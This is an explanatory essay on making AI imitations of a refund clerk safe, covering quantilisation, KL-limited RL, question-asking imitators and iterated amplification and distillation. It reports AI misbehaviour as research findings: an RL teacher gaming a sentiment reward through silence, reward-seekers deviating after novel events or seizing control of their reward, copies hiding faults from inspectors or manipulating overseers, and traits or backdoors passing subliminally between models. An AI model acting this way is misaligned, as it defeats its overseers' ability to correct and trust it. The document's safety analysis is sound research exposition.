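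A softer version of choosing the highest-scoring draft picks draft $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i}$, where $r_i$ is its score. When $\lambda$ is near zero, all drafts are about equally likely, and when it is large, the highest-scoring draft is nearly always chosen. A moderate $\lambda$ lets the owner draw many drafts without relying entirely on the reward model.

### Choosing at random from the top few per cent

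In 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed *quantilisation*, a compromise between imitating someone and maximising a score. A quantiliser ranks everything the base policy might do by its expected score. It keeps the top fraction $q$ of the probability and picks from it at random:

$$\pi_q(a) = \begin{cases} \pi_0(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With $q = 1\%$, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as before. Expected harm of any kind is therefore at most 100 times that of the base policy, even if nobody considered that harm when designing the score. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, adds that no other strategy with this guarantee can do better on the score. Choosing the best of 100 drafts also makes no action more than 100 times as likely, but its choices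 rank on average at the 99.0th percentile of the base policy, compared with the 99.5th for the quantiliser.

The guarantee is useful only for harms that are already rare. In the example of the false promises, the worst letters make up the top 2% by score, so a quantiliser with $q = 1\%$ would send only those letters, and one with $q = 50\%$ would send them 4% of the time. The guarantee protects much better against something the clerk would do once in a billion letters, such as building another AI to maximise the score. An agent that only has to score well enough might still build one, since the maximiser would certainly meet that standard. A quantiliser remains very unlikely to do so as long as the base policy gives it a very low probability.

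*When to use quantilization* examines which hidden effects the method can handle. It divides an action's true value into the score and a hidden part that the score leaves out. If the hidden part can only be harmful, and its average harm under the base policy is limited, quantilisation gives the best guarantee available. If the hidden part can be enormously good or bad, only plain imitation has a guarantee. Suppose the clerk's phone calls occasionally upset a customer badly or save one from fraud, and the score ignores both effects. A quantiliser might keep the calls that upset people and drop the ones that help. This could leave customers far worse off, even though it makes each harmful call only somewhat more likely.

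Long runs are another difficulty, because the limits multiply. If the copy quantilises three letters in a row with $q = 1\%$, a particular combination of three letters can become a million times as likely. This hardly matters when harms add up separately, as with three wrong refusals, but it matters a lot when the harm depends on the combination, such as three harmless-looking letters that together reveal a customer's identity. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilisation to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes roughly that harms add up separately. The owner could instead rank whole runs of work, which would keep the original guarantee but require the copy to consider a vast number of possible runs.

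### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Selection requires a very large number of drafts if the owner wants large improvements. By the formula above, moving 20 nats from the base policy would take more than a billion drafts for each letter. RL avoids the need for so many drafts per letter by changing the copy's weights. The copy writes some letters, the reward model scores them, and training makes the better ones more probable. The next letters come from the updated copy, so improvements can build on one another until it regularly writes letters that the base policy would almost never have written.

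Developers often limit this movement by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The copy then learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,[r(a)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $r(a)$ is the reward for action $a$ and $\beta$ is the price of each nat. The best possible policy for this objective is

$$\pi^*(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

Suppose a refusal earns a reward of 1 and an approval earns nothing. With $\beta = 1$, the copy's refusal rate rises from 10% to 23%. With $\beta = 0.5$ it rises to 45%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ to more than 99.9%. Khalaf and colleagues found a way to nearly match this optimum without training, at least for moderate values of $\beta$. Their program draws a number from a Poisson distribution, writes that many drafts and sends the best one. If the base policy's scores are spread evenly, the program's KL divergence from the base policy is at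 most 0.007 nats greater than that of the optimal policy with the same average score.

A KL limit is looser than a quantiliser's limit because it applies to an average rather than to each action. A quantiliser with $q = 1\%$ is at most 4.6 nats from its base policy and can raise the probability of leaking a file from 0.0001 to at most 0.01. A policy with a KL limit of 4.6 nats could leak a file 57% of the time, because nearly all of the allowed divergence can come from that one action.

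Other measures of distance can be even worse. The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. Cohen and colleagues show that when this distance is limited, the only actions that become more likely are ones that maximise expected reward, even if the base policy imitates the person perfectly. With a limit of 0.05, a policy could follow a plan the person would never have considered up to 5% of the time. A KL limit would rule out that plan if the base policy gave it zero probability.

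### What an imitator can't rule out

An imitator rarely has grounds for giving anything a probability of zero. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem shows that in a new situation, even an ideal imitator must assign some probability to simple behaviour that the person would never show.

The ideal imitator's prediction $\xi$ is a weighted average of the predictions of every computer program that might describe how the person acts. The imitator starts by halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length, then adjusts the weights to fit the record. The theorem also uses $K(x)$, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $x$.

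Let $U$ be the goal that the reward defines, and let $E$ be an event that has just happened for the first time, after a history $h$. Choose any target $v$ below the highest expected value of $U$ that a policy could reach. Then some policy $\pi$ exceeds that target, and for the rest of the run its divergence from the imitator, measured in bits, satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi) \le K(U) + K(E) + K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big) + d$$

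where $d$ is a constant that does not depend on the goal, the event or the length of the run.

The proof pairs each program $p$ that might describe the clerk with a slightly longer program $p'$ that contains the instruction "do what $p$ does until $E$ happens, and after that pursue $U$". If the extra instructions take $\Delta$ bits, $p'$ starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of $p$. Since $E$ does not occur in the record, $p$ and $p'$ have made identical predictions, so the record does not lower the weight of $p'$ relative to $p$. When $E$ happens, the altered programs together still hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight.

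From then on, they all predict the same reward-seeking policy $\pi$. The imitator must therefore give any series of future actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that $\pi$ gives it. An observer could gather at most $\Delta$ bits of evidence for $\pi$ over the imitator, and the KL divergence is the average of that evidence. The terms on the right of the inequality add up to $\Delta$. The third is needed because the program searches for a policy that beats the target and needs a number to determine when to stop. Cohen and colleagues admit that this term is harder to interpret than the others, though $v$ can be adjusted to make the number simpler.

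Suppose $E$ is the first letter in Norwegian and $\Delta$ is 30 bits, or about 21 nats. Left alone, the imitator might start chasing customer ratings at that point about once in a billion runs. A reward-seeker with an allowance of 21 nats could do it in every run, and would use those nats only once, however many letters followed. A quantiliser with $q = 1\%$ that ranked whole runs would raise the chance only to one in ten million.

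A longer record of the clerk's work hardly helps. It rules out some simple first-time events, since a clerk who has answered Norwegian letters for years can't receive her first one again. But the copy's trillionth letter is also easy to describe, and it will be unprecedented. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as the record gets longer, the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A reward-seeker could imitate the clerk faithfully until such an event and save its allowance for deviating until afterwards.

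The theorem shows that a KL limit would permit such a policy, but not that training would find it. No real network evaluates every program, and an actual copy might give this behaviour a much lower probability than the ideal imitator does. The result is also harmful only if pursuing $U$ is harmful. Cohen and colleagues mainly worry about an AI clever enough to see that it could permanently secure the highest reward by taking control of how people assign it. For a company that only wants letters, the more likely failure is a copy that finds a simple trick and repeats it.

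### A teacher that learned silence

A 2024 experiment by Cohen and colleagues produced a trick of this kind. In a conversation between a teacher and a student, an RL agent wrote the teacher's lines, and plain Mixtral, a language model then close to the state of the art, wrote the student's. A small model rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this rating as its reward. The conversation ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

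Plain Mixtral was also the agent's base policy. Cohen and colleagues first tried applying a fixed penalty per token, as developers commonly did. No setting they tried worked. The penalty either failed to restrain the agent once it had found a high-reward strategy or kept it from learning anything. So they built the agent so that its total divergence from the base policy over a whole conversation could not exceed a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats.

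With a budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and silence left room for many more replies before the transcript was full. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. Further silence used very little, because Mixtral predicted that a silent conversation would stay silent. The agent also used some of its budget to switch once from double to single spacing, which made room for still more replies. With 10 nats, it used nearly all of its budget trying to force complete silence but couldn't.

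GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts and preferred plain Mixtral to the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time and to the 10-nat teacher 84.7% of the time. It rated plain Mixtral more complex or unpredictable than the 20-nat teacher in 96% of comparisons. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversation without raising the budget, silence took up about the same share of the 10-nat teacher's replies and a larger share of the 20-nat teacher's. A per-token budget would not have revealed this, because the average number of nats per token falls as the silence goes on.

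Cohen and colleagues also asked whether Mixtral could have learned this silence from people. A policy that always does something its base model does once in 22,026 conversations is 10 nats away from that model. They thought it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. The agent was therefore probably much further from the people whose writing trained Mixtral than from Mixtral itself.

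This result supports part of the theorem, because the reward-seeker adopted a simple behaviour, silence, to which the imitator still gave some probability, and most of the penalty came at the start. It doesn't support the idea that behaviour is simple because it maximises reward, since silence would have been simple under any reward. The models are also old, and Mixtral imitates a huge number of writers instead of one person. But the same could happen to the clerk's copy if, for example, customers rarely left bad ratings after very short replies.

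### How far RL moves a model

The later paper *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that models trained with RL kept much more of their earlier ability on unrelated tests than models given ordinary fine-tuning on worked answers, when both reached the same performance on the new task. The researchers trained a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The RL training rewarded only success and had no KL penalty.

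The reason seems to be that RL trains a model on its own answers. Sampling answers from the base policy and discarding the wrong ones gives the closest distribution to the base, measured by $\mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{base})$, that is always right. (A quantiliser also discards answers, those below its threshold.) Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, a common form of RL leads to the closest policy that always earns the reward. Fine-tuning pulls the model toward answers someone else supplied, which may be much further from the base.

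They checked this explanation by varying the training. A model that learned only from its own correct answers kept its old abilities about as well as one trained with full RL. Adding another model's wrong answers to fine-tuning did not help in the same way. $\mathrm{KL}(\text{base}\,\|\,\text{new})$ on the new task explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models, and 96% in a small experiment with handwritten digits, where any even number counted as a correct answer for an even digit. Fine-tuning on the correct labels closest to the base policy caused even less forgetting than RL did.

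An owner who wants to teach the copy something new therefore has good reason to train it on its own attempts. But this research measured general abilities, such as answering factual questions and writing code, rather than resemblance to a person. Shenfeld and colleagues also say that nobody yet knows whether their findings hold for the largest models. The policy closest to the original that always earns the reward can also be bad. For example, if only refusals earn a reward, that policy refuses everyone in the clerk's usual style. The silent teacher also earned reward easily while staying near the base policy.

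In 2024 Cohen and colleagues described all leading language models as RL agents held close to a predictive base policy. RL is still a major stage in training the leading models of 2026, although the experiments in *RL's Razor* show that it does not need a KL penalty. Developers have reported that their models sometimes pursue reward in ways a person doing the same work would not. An owner who built a copy from one of these finished models would therefore be adding the clerk's habits to a system RL had already changed.

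### Asking when plausible models disagree

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL limit but replacing the base policy with the question-asking imitator from Cohen's earlier work on imitation without RL. This imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns it. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the remainder is the chance that the imitator asks the person what to do.

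Suppose three models of the clerk remain plausible when an unusual refund request arrives.

| | Approve | Refuse | Phone the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Model C | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Lowest probability | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 |

The lowest probabilities add up to 0.80, so the imitator asks the clerk 20% of the time. It never phones a customer on its own, because Model A gives that a probability of zero. If the clerk does sometimes phone customers, she can tell the imitator when it asks. An ordinary imitator would average the three models' probabilities, which would leave phoning available to a reward-seeker even if Model A were correct.

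The imitator ranks models by their weight after updating on the record, and counts a model as plausible if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. If the correct model of the person started with weight $w$, the chance that it ever drops out of the plausible set is at most $\alpha/w$. Setting $\alpha$ to a hundredth of $w$ therefore gives at least a 99% chance that the correct model always stays in the set.

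While the correct model is in the set, the imitator $\nu_\alpha$ never gives an action more probability than the person would. For any policy $\pi$, it follows that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{person}) \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu_\alpha)$$

A limit of 10 nats from this base policy is therefore also a limit of 10 nats from the person. If she would never send a file to a stranger, the imitator gives that action a probability of zero, and any policy within a finite KL limit must do the same. This removes the gap between the imitator and the person that the theorem depends on. When something unprecedented happens and the plausible models make different predictions, the system has to ask the person what to do.

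The requests become rarer over time. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$, the expected sum of $\theta_t^3$ over an endless run is at most

$$|\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions. The requests may never stop completely, but they can't stay frequent forever. The bound itself is far too large to be useful in planning. With two actions, $w$ equal to one in a million and $\alpha$ a hundredth of that, it is about $5 \times 10^{31}$. The imitator in the travel-agency simulation asked far less often than this worst case allows. However, the bound covers the imitator acting alone, and a reward-seeker might go looking for unfamiliar situations where the models disagree more often.

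Nobody has a practical version for large networks, because the exact method must track a vast number of models. An owner could train several networks on the clerk's record and have the copy ask her whenever the networks disagreed. Cohen and colleagues think this may be a step in the right direction, but where a mistake could be catastrophic, they are reluctant to rely on it without a strong argument that the networks cover all the plausible possibilities. Networks trained the same way on the same record might all make the same mistake, and the copy would then act without asking. The guarantee also assumes that one of the candidate models describes the person exactly, which no network is likely to do.

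The method still depends on the clerk's time. If her copy can handle 5,000 letters in one of her working days and refers 1% of them to her, she has 50 to deal with, which is her normal daily workload. The rate should fall while the work stays the same, but it would probably rise again whenever the owner gave the copy a new kind of work. Cohen and colleagues also accept that keeping a system from acting in radically inhuman ways could limit how far it surpasses people. They aim for decently superhuman performance without catastrophe.

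## Copying the augmented system and repeating the process

The tree of 11,111 copies does about 2,778 hours of work to answer each question. Its owner could collect many questions with the tree's answers and train a new copy to give such answers directly, which is called distillation. The new copy does in one run what the old one did with aids, and the owner can then give it aids of its own. ARAD relies on the same step when a copy takes over from the principal.

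*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra's summary of Christiano's plan, compares this to the Go program AlphaGo Zero. As in gwern's method, a slow search improves on the moves the network outputs, and the network is then trained to output the better moves immediately.

Repetition can make the gains grow quickly. Suppose a copy can ask ten helpers one sub-question each. In the first round the helpers are ordinary copies, so the group does the work of 11 original copies. If distillation loses nothing, one run of the next model matches that group. In the second round each helper does the work of 11, so the group does the work of 111. After four rounds a single run matches a tree of 11,111 original copies, although no question needed more than 11 runs in any round.

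```
A = a faithful copy, trained on the original's record
REPEAT
  1. Amplify. The original, or the first copy of her, answers
     questions with the help of many runs of A.
     Must hold: combining the runs adds no harmful aims.
  2. Distil. Train a new model B to give the group's answers alone.
     Must hold: B gains no new aims and keeps what she values.
  3. Check B. If it fails, stop and keep A.
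     Must hold: the check can find the faults that matter.
  4. Replace A with B.
```

Cotra also says the whole loop requires that at least some people, given enough time and memory, can keep improving without limit as their helpers improve. Her version does not include the check in step 3.

The same person, or the same first copy, stays in charge in every round. If the owner put the newest copy in charge instead, the clerk's judgement would pass through one more imperfect imitation each round. Developers could also train B by RL, using the group's judgements as the reward. One reader of Cotra's summary thought the loop would be safe with imitation but unsafe with reward.

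### How drift adds up

Suppose each round keeps 99% of some measure of resemblance, such as the share of letters on which the copy decides as the clerk would. After $n$ rounds the copy keeps $0.99^n$ of the original resemblance, or about 90% after ten rounds and 37% after a hundred. To keep 90% after a hundred rounds, each round would have to keep about 99.9%. Confirming that rate for a single round takes around 3,000 test letters with no disagreements.

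This calculation assumes that every round loses the same fraction of what is left and that nothing lost comes back. If the clerk corrects some of the group's answers before the next copy learns from them, part of the loss is reversed. Let each round also restore a fifth of what earlier rounds lost:

$$r_{n+1} = 0.99\,r_n + 0.2\,(1 - r_n)$$

Resemblance then settles at $0.2/0.21$, or about 95%, however long the loop runs.

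Errors can also grow from one copy to the next. A copy that is slightly too suspicious of customers may ask its helpers suspicious questions, and the next copy learns from the answers. If the first copy acts unlike the clerk 1% of the time, and each round multiplies the odds of this by 1.5, then after ten rounds the copy will act unlike the clerk about 37% of the time.

| What happens in each round | Resemblance after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
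|---|---|---|
| Loses 1% of what is left | 90% | 37% |
| Also restores a fifth of earlier losses | 96% | 95% |
| Odds of acting unlike her grow by half | 63% | Almost none |

The growing error is hard to notice early because the first round only raises it from 1% to about 1.5%. How far the copy drifts also depends on whether the rounds change it in the same direction. If each round moves the copy's tone one unit in a random direction, the tone will typically be about ten units from where it started after a hundred rounds, but it will be a hundred units away if a shared bias moves it the same way every time.

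### Christiano's requirement of reliability

Christiano treats rare, serious failures as a separate problem from gradual drift. Suppose a copy goes badly wrong in one run out of a hundred, and a single bad run spoils any answer that depends on it. An answer that draws on ten runs is then spoiled almost 10% of the time. If the next copy fails at that higher rate and its answers also draw on ten runs each, 63% of them are spoiled.

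His remedy is to have three copies discuss a question and each propose an action. They then vote for every proposal they approve of, and a program picks at random from those with the most votes. If sound copies always recognise a sound proposal, the group fails only when at least two copies fail. With groups of ten and a vote among three after each round, a failure rate of 0.1% falls to 0.03% in one round and keeps falling, but a rate of 1% rises to 2.6% and then to 13%. The rate falls only if it starts below about 0.35%, so the first copy already has to be quite reliable.

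Real decisions often have more than one good answer. If a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, copies that can't agree on a good one can't get the failure rate below 1%. In a long negotiation with a supplier, three copies might each have a different plan, and choosing one leaves the other two unable to take over if the copy that wrote it fails. Christiano would therefore need the copies to write a joint plan that any of them could continue. A faulty copy that is much cleverer than the others could still win the argument over what that plan should be.

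Discussion also leaves each copy less time for the question, so this method gives up some capability for reliability. Christiano thought it plausible, but not certain, that the loop could increase both overall. Voting makes failure slightly more likely on questions that each copy usually gets wrong. If each copy has a 70% chance of failing on a question, a majority of three fails 78% of the time.

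### What an imperfect copy preserves

Yudkowsky would trust an exact imitation of a good person, but he is unsure how quickly that trust should fall as the imitation gets worse, and thinks it depends on the kind of error. A copy exactly like Christiano but five IQ points less clever would still be fairly safe. A copy whose outputs are merely close to his on some numerical measure would quickly lose the guarantee of safety, because a clever adversary can do a lot with small changes. If we know only that people can't tell the copy from a human, it could have any harmful property that people can't detect.

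Imitation has to be more accurate when the process is repeated, because later models imitate groups that already contain imperfect copies. Yudkowsky would want goodness to survive both when a person is copied and when a group of those copies is copied. He also expects that a system able to learn all this would be powerful enough to hide harmful behaviour from its developers.

Yudkowsky also disputes the comparison with Go. The rules of Go determine who won, so training has an outside standard for correcting the network. He imagines a different Go network that plays better the longer it runs, up to some limit. Developers could train a second network to reach the first one's later internal states sooner, let it run on from there, and repeat the process. This would not take it past the limit, and nothing outside the network would show whether its play was improving. The clerk's letters resemble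 this case more than ordinary Go.

Christiano's reply again depends on keeping harmful optimisation out of each copy, so that its mistakes make it less useful but don't make it work against anyone. The amplified group, which is more capable than the copy, would inspect it for such optimisation, using methods that he agreed were hard to develop. Each round therefore has to keep the copy free of harmful optimisation, but doesn't have to preserve its full resemblance to the person. That might not be enough for the clerk's employer, because a copy could pass the inspection and still have lost her generosity.

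### Whether alignment can pass from one round to the next

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* that "preserving alignment" is not a valid concept, because a system is aligned only for certain tasks and certain powers. For example, a spam filter is harmless while it can't influence who sends or receives messages, but might not be if it could.

Suppose copy $A_n$ does tasks $T_n$ and can choose from policies $P_n$. If the copy is aligned within these limits, Armstrong agrees that some process could probably make its successor, $A_{n+1}$, aligned within the same limits. But the owner wants $A_{n+1}$ for the larger tasks $T_{n+1}$, with the greater powers $P_{n+1}$, and good behaviour on the old tasks doesn't ensure good behaviour on the new ones. One participant in a later discussion imagined an AI that starts at one watt and uses ten times more energy after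 every round. Nobody would object for several rounds, but after ten it would use ten gigawatts.

Armstrong also worries about selection. Suppose the clerk asks several helpers for a plan and stops at the first one she likes. Distillation then favours whatever wins her approval fastest, and after a few rounds the helpers may be very good at manipulating her. Checks for honesty can have the same effect, because they favour copies that look honest. He also says that repeating the process without a clear goal amounts to a random walk through possible minds.

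Wei Dai replied that this leaves out *corrigibility*, which is central to Christiano's plan. A corrigible system tries to help its user and keep the user in control, instead of pursuing a fixed idea of what the user values. Dai thought corrigibility might be easier to learn and might tolerate more errors, since a small mistake about values could give a system a reason to resist correction. He added that this advantage might not be real.

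In discussion with Armstrong, Christiano defined an aligned system as one that takes no unaligned actions and judges its more capable successor in a way that preserves alignment, including the successor's ability to judge the next one. The definition is meant to carry over from round to round. Armstrong accepted that this works as a chain of reasoning but found it much less intuitive than ordinary niceness. A copy of the clerk would need her kindness and considerable skill at judging minds more capable than its own, and ten years of refund letters can't show whether it has that skill. Armstrong is more hopeful about using a few rounds to help people solve the remaining problems than about running the loop indefinitely.

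### An early experiment with puzzles

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested the loop on five kinds of puzzle. In one, a shuffled list maps each of 64 numbers to a number on the list, and the system had to find where a given number ends up after up to 63 steps. It could look up only single steps. To find the result of 20 steps, it asked for the result of ten, then for the result of ten more from there.

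A hand-written program, instead of a human, divided up the questions. A second network learned to imitate it, so the program rarely had to run. The main model began by answering at random, then learned to answer the easiest questions, and used those answers to learn harder ones.

It learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. The researchers called the hand-written program between 6,000 and 24,000 times per puzzle, whereas the ordinary method needed tens of millions of correct answers. They looked more closely at the shuffled list and found that the model was always less accurate than the group it was imitating. The group was slightly less accurate on harder questions than the model was on easier ones. Each level therefore lost some accuracy, but the model still learned.

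Each puzzle had one right answer, could be divided in a known way, and involved no values that a copy could lose. Christiano and colleagues said their results gave no evidence about whether people can divide up interesting real tasks. They also suspected that many important applications would use the amplified group to provide a reward instead of answers to imitate, which would bring back the difficulties of RL.

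### What happens to a model's character

Recent experiments on language models trained repeatedly on their own outputs have had mixed results. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) studied models that at first refused harmful requests. In each round of self-distillation, the teacher saw a harmless cue that the student did not, and the student then became the next teacher. Although the training answers were safe, models from two families grew steadily more misaligned when tested on a wide range of harmful requests.

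*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found that traits usually faded or stayed the same over repeated cycles. They rarely grew with ordinary fine-tuning. They grew reliably with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another, but only when each cycle continued from the previous cycle's weights rather than restarting from the original ones.

The cue may explain part of the difference, since it could push every round the same way. An owner can't predict exactly what will happen from either result, but both suggest that the plain figure of 99% per round is too simple. Fading is reassuring when the trait is harmful, but the loop fails at its purpose if it lets the clerk's generosity fade.

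### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A student can even acquire traits from data that seems unrelated to them. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out any reference to owls and trained another instance of the same model on the numbers. This student came to prefer owls too, an effect they called *subliminal learning*.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced the effect mainly to a single direction in the model's activations. An instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations by an average of

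$$v = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(\text{trait}, x) - h(\text{neutral}, x)\big]$$

where $h$ is the activation produced by an instruction and a question $x$. The shift makes the teacher favour the animal, and it also slightly changes the numbers the teacher writes. A student that starts from the same network can match those numbers by learning a similar shift, which then makes it favour the same animal. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher as it wrote its numbers, nearly all of the effect on students disappeared.

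Students also learned shifts that the researchers had chosen at random, although these produced no recognisable preference. Training copies the difference between teacher and student whether or not anyone wants it. Routine refund calculations might therefore pass on a copy's patience with grieving customers to its successor, but they might also pass on a suspicion of customers that the copy had picked up from its notes. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often acquire traits related to the teacher's own. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), earlier work has shown capabilities and *backdoors* (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers) spreading this way too.

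An owner can't solve this by deleting every rude letter from the training data. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that people can't see the relevant patterns by inspecting it.

The effect may be less common than these experiments suggest. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it was strongest for adapters of moderate size and disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights. It also depended on the surrounding text. At one adapter size, a student trained with its usual opening instruction mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with that instruction and 12.9% without it, compared with a baseline of 8.9%. Blank and colleagues likewise found subliminal learning only with adapters.

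Training all the weights would therefore probably remove much of this danger, but it would cost more. An owner who uses adapters to save money could easily recreate the conditions that favour the danger by using the same base model and opening instruction in every round. Changing the base model should help, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits can pass between different models when the teacher answers a broad range of questions.

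### Checks between rounds and what they cost

The owner should compare each new copy with the original, not just with the copy before it. A rule that accepts any copy within 1% of its predecessor would accept all hundred copies in the first calculation, although the last keeps only 37% of the resemblance. *SAHOO* (2026), a framework for monitoring self-improving systems, measures drift from the initial model for this reason.

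At 50 letters a day, the clerk needs 46 working days to answer the usual 2,300 test letters. Each new copy can then answer the same letters quickly. She has to replace the letters eventually, because an owner who keeps choosing copies by their scores on one set will end up with copies suited to that set. The letters also test only tasks she can do herself, so the test does not resolve Armstrong's objection.

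For harder tasks, Hubinger describes having a person inspect each new model with help from the previous one, looking for deception and other dangerous behaviour. Together, the inspectors are at least as capable as the group that the new model learned to imitate. But the inspection could fail if the new model has found a more efficient way to do the same work and become stronger than its inspectors, or if hiding a fault is easier than finding it. It also requires good tools for examining a network's internals, and the loop could stall if no model is transparent enough to pass. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* offers a narrower tool, which identifies hidden traits from an adapter's changes to the weights, without the training data.

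Fresh human data can correct drift as well as detect it. The clerk would answer new questions with the latest helpers, and the next copy would learn from her decisions. Dividing up as many questions as the 2018 puzzles needed would take her between 500 and 2,000 hours, at five minutes per question. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need far more. Armstrong warns that helpers can steer a person's decision through their summaries without lying, so the clerk should also do some of the work unaided. Starting every round from the same original weights needs less of her time but more computing, because training can't build on the last round's weights.

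The owner also needs a rule for when to stop, and shouldn't leave that decision to the model. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), six models repeatedly revised their own standing instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 settled on a final version in every run, typically after one to three revisions, while GPT-4o almost never did. Even when a model settles on a version, the clerk might reject it.

A rule might set a maximum number of rounds and a minimum score for resemblance to the original, both fixed before the loop begins. A failed check should end the loop until someone finds the cause. If a faulty copy has a 5% chance of passing by luck, an owner who keeps training and testing faulty copies has a 64% chance of accepting one within 20 attempts. Stopping early gives up any gains from later rounds. But if each round keeps 99% of the resemblance, four rounds keep about 96%, and in the ideal case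 one run of the resulting copy does the work of 11,111 runs of the original.
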